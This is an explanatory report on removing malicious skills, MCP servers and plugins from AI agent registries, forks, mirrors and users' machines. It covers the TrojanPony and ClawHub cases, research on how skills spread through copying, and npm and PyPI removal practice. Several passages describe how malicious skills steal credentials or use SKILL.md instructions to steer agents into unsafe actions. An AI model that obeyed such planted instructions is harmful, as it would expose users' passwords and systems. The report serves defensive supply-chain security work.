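# Coordinated Takedown of Malicious Components Across AI Agent Registries

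## What are agent components, and where are copies of them kept?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by reading files, running commands and calling other services. People extend their agents with add-ons written by strangers, mostly skills, MCP servers and plugins. In this report, a *component* is any of these add-ons. Registries are services that list components so that people or agents can find and install them. A registry may store the files itself or only link to them.

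Many registries copy their lists from one another or from the code-hosting site GitHub, so one component can end up in many places. When the operators of one registry discover that a component is malicious and remove it, copies often remain elsewhere. Coordinated takedown is the attempt to deal with all of those copies, including the ones on users' machines.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, an agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup. It reads the full instructions only when a task seems to call for them, and opens the other files later still. According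 to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025. Several dozen agent products now support it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex.

On a developer's own computer, a skill's scripts generally run with the user's permissions, so they can open any file or password the user can. This varies by product. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a confined environment) on Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full privileges under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where isolation is optional. The model receives only a script's output, never its source. The user approves a skill once, and that approval carries over to later sessions. Because the approval attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text,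 it also covers instructions that someone alters afterwards.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes local servers, which typically run on the user's machine, from remote ones, which run on a service's infrastructure and which agents reach at a web address. A local server can have the same access as a skill's script. A remote server has no direct access to the user's disk, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and returns text that the agent reads and may act on.

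A plugin is a bundle that an agent product installs as one unit. In Claude Code, it can contain skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. Plugins run with the user's permissions, or as Anthropic puts it, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, Kapner (2026) complains that the plugin ecosystem has no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing. The complaint about sandboxing seems a little too strong, because Claude Code has isolation modes, but users have to turn them on.

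Installing a component mostly means copying files. *skills*, a command-line installer from the web-hosting company Vercel, takes the address of a GitHub repository, or any other repository that uses the version-control system git, and copies the skill into the folder where the user's agent looks for skills. No registry is needed, and the installer supports more than seventy agent products. For a local MCP server, the user's machine usually fetches a package from npm or PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. For a remote server, the user only adds its address to the agent's settings.

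### How components differ from ordinary packages

The operators of npm and PyPI have years of experience removing malicious code, but some of the assumptions behind their methods do not hold for agent components.

The harmful part of a skill may be plain English. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate attacks in bundled scripts from attacks in the instructions, where a sentence in SKILL.md can steer the agent into unsafe actions without any malicious code. A scanner cannot simply flag text that gives an agent orders, because every skill consists of such text. Vercel acknowledges this in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, writing, "Skills are prompt injections by design". A prompt injection is text planted to redirect a model. Vercel's automated reviewer therefore checks whether a user could read the skill and understand what it will do.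 Prose is also easy to reword. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, changes if any byte changes, so a reworded copy no longer matches the original's hash.

Many skills have no version number. The name and version of an npm package together identify one fixed set of files, but the Agent Skills format requires only a name and a description and leaves the version to an optional block of free-form metadata. A warning about "version 1.2" of a skill may therefore refer to nothing that anyone can look up. Users can choose to fix the exact copy they install with a command that GitHub (2026) added, which installs a skill at a given tag or commit (one recorded state of a repository). The format also has no structured list of dependencies (other software that the skill needs) and their versions, only an optional free-text compatibility field where an author may mention required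 software. If a skill's script fetches a package each time it runs without naming a version, an attacker can publish a malicious version of that package after reviewers have passed the skill. If npm then removes the package, a registry can't reliably tell from the skills' headers which skills relied on it.

The operator of a remote MCP server can replace the program behind its address without changing any file on the user's machine. Some skills can change in a similar way, because they send the agent to a web page for further instructions. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822 referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Passing a check gives little assurance about how those skills will behave later.

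### Malicious, vulnerable and poor components

A malicious component is designed to do harm. A vulnerable one contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, and a poor one just works badly. A vulnerability is usually fixed with a corrected version, which an honest author will want to supply. The author of a malicious component won't want to fix it, so the remedy is to remove it.

Telling malicious components from vulnerable ones takes work. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it showed behaviour such as stealing credentials or running remote code, and its design pointed to intent. One example is a calculator skill with a script that opens a connection giving an attacker control of the machine. They began with 98,380 skills from two registries. Pattern matching, with a language model to help read the instructions, flagged 4,287. The researchers ran these in isolated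 containers baited with fake credentials, where 762 did something suspicious. Manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 27 of those flagged. Some of the others may also have been malicious, since each container had a 60-second time limit and a skill could wait longer than that before acting. Even so, a registry that removed everything its scanner flagged would mostly remove honest authors' work.

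### One skill and its copies

Suppose an author publishes a skill called tidy-invoices in a public GitHub repository. The skill renames scanned invoices, and one line in its script also sends the user's cloud passwords to the author. (The skill is invented, but the services around it work as described.)

GitHub is the source host, the service that holds the files themselves. The author or GitHub can delete the repository, and GitHub can also disable access to it. These steps don't remove copies that people have already made.

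The skill then appears in a registry such as skills.sh, which is run by Vercel and lists skills stored in their authors' GitHub repositories. Vercel can drop the listing, but the files remain on GitHub, and anyone who has the install command from a blog post can still use it. A listing can also outlast its skill. A user's post on Vercel's forum, *Why is a deleted skill still listed on skills.sh*, describes a harmless case in which a developer had renamed a skill and the page for the old name was still live. skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs people who have a problem with a skill to open an issue in the author's repository, so a report of the tidy-invoices theft would go to the person responsible for it.

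An aggregator is a registry that fills its list by copying from other registries or by crawling source hosts. It may list tidy-invoices without the developer's knowledge. TanStack's *Get Listed on the Registry* describes an aggregator that periodically searches npm for packages with a certain keyword, downloads them and indexes every SKILL.md inside, with no submission step. Aggregators of MCP servers are expected to collect new entries from the official Model Context Protocol registry about once an hour. Only the aggregator's operators can delete its entry for a component. If they stored just a link, it breaks when the GitHub repository is removed, but if they stored the files, visitors can still download them. Visitors can also download removed files from a mirror, a service that keeps a synchronised copy of another service's files, until its next synchronisation, and after that if the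 mirror's software does not copy deletions.

Another GitHub user has made a fork, a copy of the repository under a different account on the same source host. The fork's owner and GitHub can delete it, but the author of tidy-invoices cannot. According to *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*, a page in GitHub's Enterprise Server documentation, deleting a public repository leaves its public forks in place, and the oldest active fork becomes the new parent of the rest. GitHub also doesn't automatically remove forks when it removes the original over a copyright complaint. It asks the complainant to identify each infringing fork, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*. Malware removals come under a different policy, so the copyright rule is only an analogy.

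A second developer now installs tidy-invoices for a project at work. By default, Vercel's installer puts the skill in the project's folder, so the developer can commit it and share it with the team. Once it is committed, the project's repository also contains a copy. The project's maintainers can delete the folder, but git keeps earlier commits, and colleagues who downloaded the project still have the skill until they update.

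The last copy is the one installed in a user's home folder, where the agent can load it in every project. The user or the machine's administrator can delete it, but Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skills framework for sending a revocation to it. Plugins are similar. Anthropic explains that installing one from a hosted Claude Code marketplace puts a copy in a local cache. Removing the marketplace from the machine also uninstalls its plugins, but the user has to know there is a reason to remove it. Deleting an installed skill does not recover the passwords it stole, or remove instructions it may have written into files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent still reads at the start of every session.

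### What "takedown" can mean

People use the word for actions with quite different effects.

| Action | Who can take it | What it does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | A registry | Removes the component from the registry's list | The files at the source host and every copy |
| Quarantine | A registry or source host | Blocks installation during an investigation, and is reversible | Copies that people took earlier |
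| Deletion at the source host | The author or the host | Removes the original files and breaks links to them | Forks, stored copies and installed copies |
| Account ban | A registry or source host | Stops the publisher from using that account | Copies under other accounts, and the publisher's freedom to open a new one |
| Tombstone | A registry or source host | Leaves a record that the component was removed, and keeps its name from being reused | Everything outside that service |
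| Remote disabling | The maker of an agent product, or an organisation's administrator | Switches off or uninstalls copies on users' machines | Stolen data and changes to other files |

Delisting means different things on different registries. Vercel hides suspicious skills from the rankings and search results of skills.sh, but anyone with the direct address can still open the page, which carries a warning. A component can also be delisted without being malicious. Cursor's *Marketplace security* says that plugins may lose their listing if their authors fail to resolve reported security or stability problems, so another registry that copied such a removal without the reason could label a merely unreliable plugin as malware.

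Deletion at the source host has different limits. GitHub forbids using its platform to deliver malicious executables but allows people to post malware for research. When attackers abuse such dual-use material on a very large scale, GitHub may restrict that particular instance. It says these restrictions are temporary where feasible and are not meant to remove every copy permanently. The text of tidy-invoices could therefore break the rules in its author's repository and be allowed in a researcher's collection, so GitHub cannot decide what to delete by matching files alone. GitHub also runs npm, which it treats as a place for installing and running code, not for research.

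A tombstone reserves the name of a removed component. If the registry freed the name instead, somebody else could claim it and reach everyone who still has the old install command.

### Exposure time and its four delays

Exposure time is the time during which a malicious copy can still be installed or can still run. Counting from the day the component first appears, it splits into four delays:

$$T_{\text{exposure}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{inform}} + T_{\text{reach}}$$

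The detection stage ends when somebody notices the harmful behaviour. The decision stage ends when a person or system with the authority to remove the component removes it. The notification stage ends when the operators of other registries, source hosts and agent products know about the decision, which they could learn from a removal notice, a machine-readable message that identifies a component judged malicious and removed. The last stage, reaching installed copies, ends on a given machine when the copy there is gone or no longer runs.

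Suppose a researcher spots the tidy-invoices skill five days after publication, and the first registry delists it on day six. News of the delisting reaches an aggregator on day nine, and a developer who installed the skill from the aggregator deletes it on day twenty. The developer's copy could therefore run for two weeks after the first registry removed its listing. If that registry had delisted the skill as soon as the researcher spotted it, and the later steps had taken just as long, the developer would have deleted it only one day sooner.

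The sum simplifies real cases. Two registries may detect the same skill independently, and an aggregator whose staff will not act on another registry's word must repeat the deciding delay. The delay in reaching users can shrink to almost nothing for a remote MCP server, because shutting it down cuts off everybody at once. For a skill in a project folder that no one has looked at since it was committed, that delay may never end.

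## Why do malicious skills stay available after they are removed?

On 26 November 2026, the security company AIR Security reported on a campaign it named TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been posting fake "improved" versions of popular skills and plugins on GitHub. The fakes worked like the originals but also installed a Windows trojan that steals passwords and access tokens. The account that first published them no longer existed by the time of the report. But AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

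### What was left of TrojanPony

The numbers in this table come from a Chinese news report on AIR's findings, IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026).

| Repositories carrying the malware | Number | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Forks of the fake skills | 413 | Each fork's owner, or GitHub |
| A fake PC version of the game *GTA VI* and related repositories | 51 | The accounts that posted them, or GitHub |
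| Real projects of one developer whose access token the attacker had stolen | 20 | The developer, by deleting the added files |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 | The attacker, or GitHub |

Bots had forked the fake game 50 times. If those forks are among the 51, then forks make up 463 of the 487 repositories, or 95%. GitHub should have been able to find them easily, because it records which repositories belong to the same family of forks. It is unclear why the forks were still there. GitHub may have removed the attacker's account without checking them, or the attacker may have deleted the account, in which case GitHub's staff might not have known there was anything to clean up.

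The 20 real projects are harder to deal with. One had about 3,300 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), and GitHub could not delete it without destroying the developer's own work.

*Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn, 2026) reported that the fake version of a skill called ponytail was also still listed on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR's report. The page offered an install command and showed passing results from three security scanners. Since skills.sh lists files that stay in the author's repository, the command had probably stopped working when the account disappeared, unless Vercel keeps its own copy. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scanners check a skill's written instructions, whereas this malware was in executable files in the same folder. If Vercel relies on those scanners to decide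 which listings to hide, the passing results gave it no reason to hide this one.

There is little sign of a clean-up since then. Faisal wrote on 1 December that more than 400 copies were still online, but that figure seems to be AIR's count from five days earlier. Nobody knows how many machines the trojan infected. On 7 December, Baskin (2026), in *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*, described a campaign with the same trojan in more than seven times as many repositories as the 487 AIR found. Those repositories pose as ordinary software downloads and may include some of AIR's.

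### The ClawHub archive

ClawHub is the main registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Copies of its removed skills were in openclaw/skills, a public GitHub repository that ClawHub's own operators kept as an archive of every version of every skill. The archive dates from 6 January 2026, according to *openclaw/skills* (2026), its entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects.

A month later, OpenSourceMalware, a team that tracks malicious open-source software, found that the operators were removing malicious skills from ClawHub's database but leaving them in the archive. *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reports that a simple search of the archive turned up all 40 skills from one campaign. Many people were cloning the whole archive for their own use, including the malicious skills. The team had raised the problem with OpenClaw's developers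 several times, without result.

People had reason to mistake the archive for the proper place to get skills. Ecosyste.ms shows that several community-made link collections pointed to it, and some called it OpenClaw's official skills repository. By 14 February it had 960 stars and 294 forks. A malicious skill could remain in any of those forks even if OpenClaw's developers deleted it from the archive.

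OpenClaw's developers seem to have responded by adding a warning to the archive's front page. One fork, *oogdevs/skills*, preserves the page from around 18 February, when it described the contents only as a backup. A copy from March, *haosdent/skills*, includes a new disclaimer that the archive may contain malicious skills. It states, "We do retain them for a short time for further analysis", and advises people to download skills only from the ClawHub site. Keeping malicious skills for analysis is reasonable in a private research collection, but strange in a public repository that anyone can clone with one command.

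OpenClaw's developers do not appear to have announced a purge of the archive. In March, Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub through its "public Git mirror" (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). That mirror is presumably the same repository, so the archive was apparently still a normal way to get skills in bulk.

Taking one website offline disarmed every copy of the 40 skills at once. The skills' text contained no malicious code. It told users to download a supposedly required tool from a website the attacker had hosted with Vercel, and that site was offline by 9 February. From then on, the copies on ClawHub, in the archive, in its forks and on users' machines all pointed to an address that no longer worked. This only works when the harmful part of a skill is hosted outside it. The TrojanPony fakes included the malware,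 and at least two of the attacker's server names still worked on the day of AIR's report.

### How common copying is

TrojanPony and the ClawHub archive could be unusual cases. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that researchers have used to measure how often people copy skills in general. It contains the SKILL.md files found by searching GitHub, including every copy, with each file's repository and path. The dataset covers 259,596 repositories and 1,612,846 distinct skills, and half of its SKILL.md files are verbatim copies of another file. The true amount of copying is probably higher, because the dataset covers only public repositories and GitHub's search includes a fork only when it has more stars than the original.

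A list of copies can't be used to determine who copied from whom, or whether the copies change when the original does. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) tried to work out both from git commit dates. Seddik left out forks and any skill from before October 2025, then collected the history of every remaining SKILL.md file in GitSkills. This gave 2,193,119 adoptions, meaning instances of a repository acquiring a skill. Each adoption is dated to the first commit containing the skill, or to the creation of the repository if that is later, because a copied repository can include history older than itself.

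Seddik then had to guess where each copy came from. Different versions of one skill, linked by edits, count as a single lineage. When a commit adds ten or more SKILL.md files, Seddik takes the lineages that had already appeared elsewhere and looks for one earlier repository that held at least half of them. If there is one, it counts as the source. Suppose a developer commits twelve skills to a project, ten of which have appeared elsewhere, and one older repository already had seven of those ten. Seddik would treat the older repository as the source and record seven skills as copied from it. The other three of the ten would count as individual adoptions with no known source, as would any skill that arrives in a smaller commit.

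To check the method, Seddik used 1,534 folders in which an installation program had recorded where and when it got the skill. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded date in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source had the skill earlier in 99.1%. But the method identified that source in only 26.7%. It usually selects a large catalogue that many people copy from, even when a developer got the skill elsewhere. The dates therefore look reliable, but the links look much less so. An investigator could use this network to see which repositories distribute the most skills, but shouldn't use it to decide who gave a malicious skill to whom.

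Most repositories, 64.2%, share no skill with any other. Among the rest, people mostly copy whole catalogues, and a few repositories are the source of almost all the copies. Seddik measures this concentration with a negative binomial distribution, in which the number of onward copies has mean $\mu$ and variance

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}.$$

The smaller $k$ is, the more the copying depends on a few cases. Seddik estimates $k = 0.086$, which makes the second term almost twelve times the square of the mean. Most adoptions lead to no further copies, but one skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 adopters through twelve generations of copies.

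### Whether copies follow their source

If copies usually changed when their source did, an author or source host could clean up most of them by fixing the original. Seddik tested in two ways whether copies change with their source.

The first test measured how often identical copies of a skill change together. Repositories that hold exactly the same version of a skill in a given week form a group, and a change to the group is consistent if every member moves to the same next version. Only 11.1% of changes were consistent, and almost none were when the copies belonged to different owners. The odds of a consistent change were 3.32 times as high when a group had a single owner, perhaps because a person who updates a skill in one project also updates it in the others. Seddik also followed groups over time, and only 4.0% of them ever changed consistently.

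That test is strict, because a single neglected copy makes the whole group fail. The second test measures the share of individual copies that follow a later edit of their source, which was 20.9%. The same edit can affect the two figures differently. Suppose tidy-invoices is in five repositories, the author edits the original, and one of the other four owners updates their copy. The group has not changed consistently, so it fails the first test, even though one copy in four has followed its source.

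A follow rate of 20.9% is low even for copied software. Seddik cites research in which between 47% and 84% of copied code files adopted security fixes from the original. The comparison is rough, because a security fix is more urgent than an ordinary edit to a skill, and some developers may have seen an edit and decided against it.

Both tests measure edits, but a takedown is a deletion. People would probably remove even fewer copies after a deletion than they update after an edit, because a deletion gives them no new version to install, and a developer with a working copy may never notice that the original is gone. However, nobody appears to have measured this directly, and people might act faster on a malware warning than on a routine edit.

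Seddik recommends that platforms distribute versioned references instead of copies. A reference points to one fixed version at the source, and the user's machine fetches that version when it needs the skill. If GitHub removed the source, every new installation through a reference would fail. But an honest author who deleted a repository would also break everyone's setup, and references would not affect files that a machine had already downloaded.

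### Whether reviewing a few repositories would help

If most copies come from a few repositories, reviewers might prevent a lot of copying by checking those first. To estimate how much, Seddik flagged a skill as dangerous if it contained executable files, approved the agent's use of tools in advance, or instructed the agent to do something risky. In a sample of 200 skills, 98.3% of those flagged had such a capability, and the method flagged 80.9% of the skills that had one.

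The flags mark what a skill can do but don't establish that its author meant harm. Many legitimate skills need to run a program, so the results below cover risky skills in general, and malicious ones may be a small part of these.

Seddik then modelled how people choose where to copy from. The probability that a copier picks repository $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all the repositories that the copier could have picked, and the score $u_i$ depends on the logarithms of four things: the number of skills the repository holds, how often others have copied from it, its stars and its age. Past copying had a large effect. For smaller batches of skills its coefficient was 1.64, so doubling the number of past copies roughly triples the odds that the next copier picks the same repository.

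Seddik tested the audits by ranking repositories with data from before 1 April 2026, then using later data to estimate what reviewing them would have prevented. He assumed that reviewers would remove every flagged skill from the repositories they checked, and counted the later high-risk adoptions this would have prevented, including copies of copies. Reviewing the 100 repositories the model scored highest would have prevented 14.9% of these adoptions, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. The model also did better when Seddik moved the dividing date to 1 March or 1 May.

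Another reason stars are a poor guide is that people can buy them. Faisal reports that five of the TrojanPony repositories reached GitHub's list of trending projects with a combined 2,482 stars, and AIR's researchers suspect that the attacker bought many of those stars. A reviewer could instead count how often others have copied from each repository. Ranking by that count identified 4.0 times as much later copying as ranking by stars.

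The 14.9% figure is probably optimistic. The calculation seems to leave out developers who, unable to copy a skill from one repository, would have found it in another. With so many duplicates around, there would surely have been some. Reviewers would also have to judge each flagged skill, and would leave the legitimate ones in place. Even if Seddik chose the 100 repositories with hindsight, reviewing them would have prevented only about a quarter of the high-risk adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills. Reviewing a source also does nothing about the copies people have already made.

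Seddik found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week. A registry that removes a malicious skill within days could therefore prevent most of the copying. But the finding describes how skills usually spread, and an attacker with bots can create dozens of forks much faster.

Seddik excluded forks, so the 413 forks that kept the fake skills available would not appear in this network. *Skill Constellations* therefore offers good evidence about skills that developers copy into their own projects, but almost none about forks, which made up most of TrojanPony.

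### Why forks and look-alike repositories survive

A fork of a removed skill stays available because it belongs to someone else, who may have made it months ago and forgotten about it. Other forks belong to bots the attacker controls, so asking their owners to delete them won't work. Only GitHub can deal with hundreds of forks at once. Van der Sar (2026), in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, reports that GitHub applied a single copyright notice about four files to all of a project's forks.

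That approach fails if the attacker uploads the same files as a new repository, because GitHub then has no record connecting the two. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes thousands of such repositories, all from different accounts and none of them forks. Orchid came across two of them by chance and reported them to GitHub. GitHub had not replied two weeks later, and took about another month to write that it had removed them. Orchid found the rest with a script that searched for a pattern they shared.

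GitHub acted much faster in a case from August but missed a second copy. Veiss (2026), in *The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*, reported a malicious imitation of book-to-skill, a popular project that turns PDF books into skills. GitHub removed the repository and its owner's account six days later. Veiss then compared every repository of the same name with the genuine one and found another malicious imitation, from a different account, which was still online in mid-September.

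Veiss also explains why outsiders have trouble finding such copies. GitHub doesn't let users search for files by content hash or index the contents of zip archives, and the account in question was too new and too small to appear in code search. GitHub's own staff may have better tools. Everyone else mostly has to guess names, unless they build a clone detector, a program that compares files for similarity.

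### Why copies in projects survive

Once a skill is in a project's repository, usually nothing links it to its source. The maintainers could delete it quickly, but somebody has to tell them, and whoever removed the original generally doesn't know who the maintainers are. Seddik's results suggest that most maintainers won't find out by checking for updates.

GitHub could disable the whole repository, but that would punish the maintainers for somebody else's malware. The same problem arises with the 20 projects that the TrojanPony attacker hijacked. The sensible remedy there is for the developer to replace the stolen token before removing the added files, because otherwise the attacker could put the malware back.

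Malicious skills are even harder to find in private repositories. Neither Seddik nor GitSkills had access to these, and AIR's count covers only public ones. Companies may well keep many of their skills in private repositories. An administrator can search a company's own repositories for a malicious skill, but needs a reliable description of what to look for.

### Why archives survive

Removed skills stay available in archives, which are meant to preserve them. The people who run an archive may have a good reason to keep malicious skills, as OpenClaw's developers said they did, because researchers need examples to study. But this caused a problem with openclaw/skills because the repository was both a research collection and a place where many users got skills.

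OpenClaw's developers could fix this by moving malicious skills to a private repository as soon as they remove them from ClawHub. Because git keeps earlier commits, they would also have to rewrite the public repository's history, and everyone who has cloned it would then have to download it again or repair their copy. GitHub could disable the whole public repository, but that would cut off tens of thousands of harmless skills to block a few hundred malicious ones.

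### Why listings survive

A listing is the easiest thing to remove, since the registry's operators control it completely. It stays up when they don't know anything is wrong. If the registry links to GitHub, they could regularly check whether each repository still exists and hide the listing if it doesn't. That check would have caught the fake ponytail even if no scanner recognised the malware. It would also hide legitimate skills whose authors had renamed or deleted their repositories, but those listings don't work properly anyway.

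A dead listing can still do some harm until the operators remove it. A user who sees its passing scan results may believe the skill is safe, search for the same name and install it from a fork. The old install command is also a risk if GitHub lets someone else register the account name.

Checking for missing repositories doesn't help if the attacker has published the same skill in several registries. Trend Micro found that the attackers in one campaign had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to both ClawHub and another registry, SkillsMP. ClawHub's operators can delete only the copies on ClawHub, so the rest stay available until SkillsMP's operators learn about them and delete them.

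## How do npm and PyPI remove malicious packages and their mirrored copies?

npm and PyPI have an advantage over most skill registries, which is that they store the files people install. When their staff remove a malicious package, the old install command stops delivering it to almost everyone. But mirrors and users' machines may still have copies, and neither registry has a reliable way to delete those.

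### How npm removes a package

Since July 2026, GitHub, which runs npm, has scanned new packages for malware at publication, before anyone can install them. The scan usually delays a package by about five minutes. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it, and the publisher of a blocked package may be able to appeal. Some legitimate packages, such as security-testing tools, resemble malware. GitHub is starting to require their publishers to declare this in the package's metadata and add a file explaining the legitimate use. Later versions can't drop the declaration.

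Users can report malware with a button on the package's page. The form asks for the affected versions and a description of the malware, preferably with code examples. According to npm's documentation, staff then confirm the report, remove the package, publish a placeholder under the same name and issue a public advisory. They also decide whether to ban the account that uploaded the package.

npm's placeholder for a removed malicious package, called *security-holder*, is a harmless package whose version number is usually 0.0.1-security. npm makes it the latest version, so anyone who runs the old install command without naming a version gets the placeholder. In the placeholder's text, npm explains that the original contained malicious code and that its security team removed it.

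If attackers add malware to a useful package, the staff remove only the malicious version and publish an advisory, as they explained in a GitHub discussion. Users of earlier versions can keep using them.

Keeping a removed package's name occupied has become more important now that language models recommend packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested which package names current models suggest. At least 23 of the suggested names had hosted malware that the registries later removed, including 13 npm names that already had a placeholder and 10 PyPI names where the package was gone. If an attacker could register one of those names again, a coding agent might install the new malware on a model's advice.

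Placeholders are also easy to undo. *npm Tooling Bug Incorrectly Marks One-Character Packages as Security Holders* (Gooding, 2026) describes a bug that put placeholders on more than a dozen legitimate packages, with names such as "c" and "3". The older versions were still there, and npm had fixed the problem by that evening. If the bug had deleted the packages, recovery would have been much harder.

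### Why npm limits deletion

npm learned in 2016 that removing harmless code can do a lot of damage. npm's account of the episode begins with a dispute over the package name "kik". The developer Azer Koçulu lost the dispute and withdrew 273 packages without warning, including left-pad, a small piece of code that many thousands of projects used, often without knowing it. Their installations began failing at a rate of hundreds per minute.

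Another developer published an identical left-pad within ten minutes but numbered it 1.0.0. Many projects required exactly version 0.0.3, so npm had to restore the original from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

npm then changed its rules. Under npm's 2016 policy, authors could withdraw a version themselves only in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask the support staff, who would refuse if the removal broke other packages. If an author withdrew every version, npm would put a placeholder in its place. Other people could ask for the name, and npm expected to agree in most cases. That seems too generous for a name that once delivered malware, although the policy was mainly about packages that authors had abandoned.

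npm's current rules are a little more flexible and let authors withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other npm package depends on it. They can now also withdraw older packages without asking, as long as nothing depends on the package, it has a single owner, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week (npm, 2020). npm recommends deprecating anything else, which leaves the package installable but shows a warning. Nobody can ever reuse a withdrawn version number.

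These limits apply to authors. npm's security staff can still remove malware that thousands of projects depend on, but doing so will probably break some of those projects.

### How PyPI removes a package

On PyPI, any logged-in user can press "Report project as malware". According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024), the reporter must give a reason and link to the file or lines that show the problem. An administrator then reviews the report. According to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), administrators check the package's contents, its history and its owner's history, and look for technical signs of an attack.

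People have to do this because scanners raise so many false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of official PyPI malware checks on a collection of malicious and harmless packages. The checks caught 99% of the malicious packages, but about half of the packages they flagged were harmless. That share would be much higher on PyPI itself, where most packages are harmless.

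Until 2024, a PyPI administrator who confirmed a report had one main option, deleting the whole project. That was nearly impossible to reverse, and PyPI had only one full-time security employee to make such decisions. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) introduced a milder step. Installers can't find a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and removed all but one. They cleared that one after its owner fixed a violation of the rule against deliberately unreadable code. So in the administrators' judgement, the reports that led to a quarantine were nearly always right.

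When administrators delete a project, they often ban its name too, and PyPI never allows a deleted file's name to be reused. Someone who later tries to install the project gets an error but no explanation. The files may still exist out of public view. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI has about 36 terabytes of deleted releases and abandoned uploads in cold storage, roughly as much as it offers for download.

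In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) said it had processed more than 2,000 malware reports. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. These times are impressive for such a small team, but they don't include how long the malware was available before anyone reported it.

### Status markers

At first, a person could see on PyPI's website that a project was in quarantine, but a program had no standard way to find out. Woodruff and Tuesca (2025), in *PEP 792*, proposed a fix, which the Python community accepted that July. (A PEP is a formal proposal to change Python or its tools.) Each project now has one of four statuses:

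| Status | Meaning | Can people install it? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The default | Yes |
| Archived | The owner expects no more updates | Yes |
| Deprecated | The project is obsolete | Yes |
| Quarantined | The project is unsafe, for example because of malware | No |

PyPA's current standard, *Project Status Markers*, requires a package index to refuse new uploads to a quarantined project and to offer none of its files. Installers may show a warning so that users know why the installation failed. Mirrors can also read the markers, which PyPI began publishing in August 2025. PyPI supports all of them except "deprecated".

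The standard has no status for projects that administrators have removed. When they delete a project, its page disappears, presumably along with the status marker. A mirror that checks PyPI once a day could therefore miss a quarantine that lasted a few hours and ended in deletion. The standard has an optional field for explaining a status, but PyPI (2025) was not using it when it launched the markers. Without a reason, the operator of another registry can't tell confirmed malware from suspected malware.

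### Why a deletion may not reach a mirror

According to npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, several thousand mirrors follow npm's stream of changes and copy new packages within two or three seconds. When somebody withdraws a package, npm sends the mirrors a "delete" event, but it can't make their operators act on it. npm advises authors who accidentally publish a password to change it, because they will never get every copy back.

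PyPI's mirrors synchronise periodically. The mirror's software downloads new files, but a file deleted from PyPI stays on the mirror unless the software compares the two lists and deletes whatever is missing from PyPI. There is a reasonable argument for keeping deleted files, because some organisations run mirrors so that their software keeps working when a package is removed. A mirror that copied every deletion would also have copied the removal of left-pad from npm.

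Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 malicious PyPI packages. Tsinghua University's mirror had 1,661 (81.62%), Tencent's had 66.93%, and Alibaba's mirror, Aliyun, had only five packages. The researchers note that some ways of building a mirror, such as using the program Bandersnatch, can leave deleted packages in place.

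The high percentages are probably misleading. Most of the sample came from lists of known malware, and when PyPI no longer had a package, the researchers looked for it on mirrors, including Tsinghua's and Tencent's. A package that no mirror had kept was therefore unlikely to get into the sample. The difference between Tsinghua and Aliyun is more useful because it suggests that a mirror's operators can avoid the problem by choosing the right method.

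The abstract of the same study reports that over 72% of malicious packages remained for an extended period after discovery. This figure comes from the download records of 861 packages. For 622 of them, more time passed between discovery and the last download than between release and discovery. The records don't show how many packages stayed on mirrors, and researchers may have made some of the late downloads.

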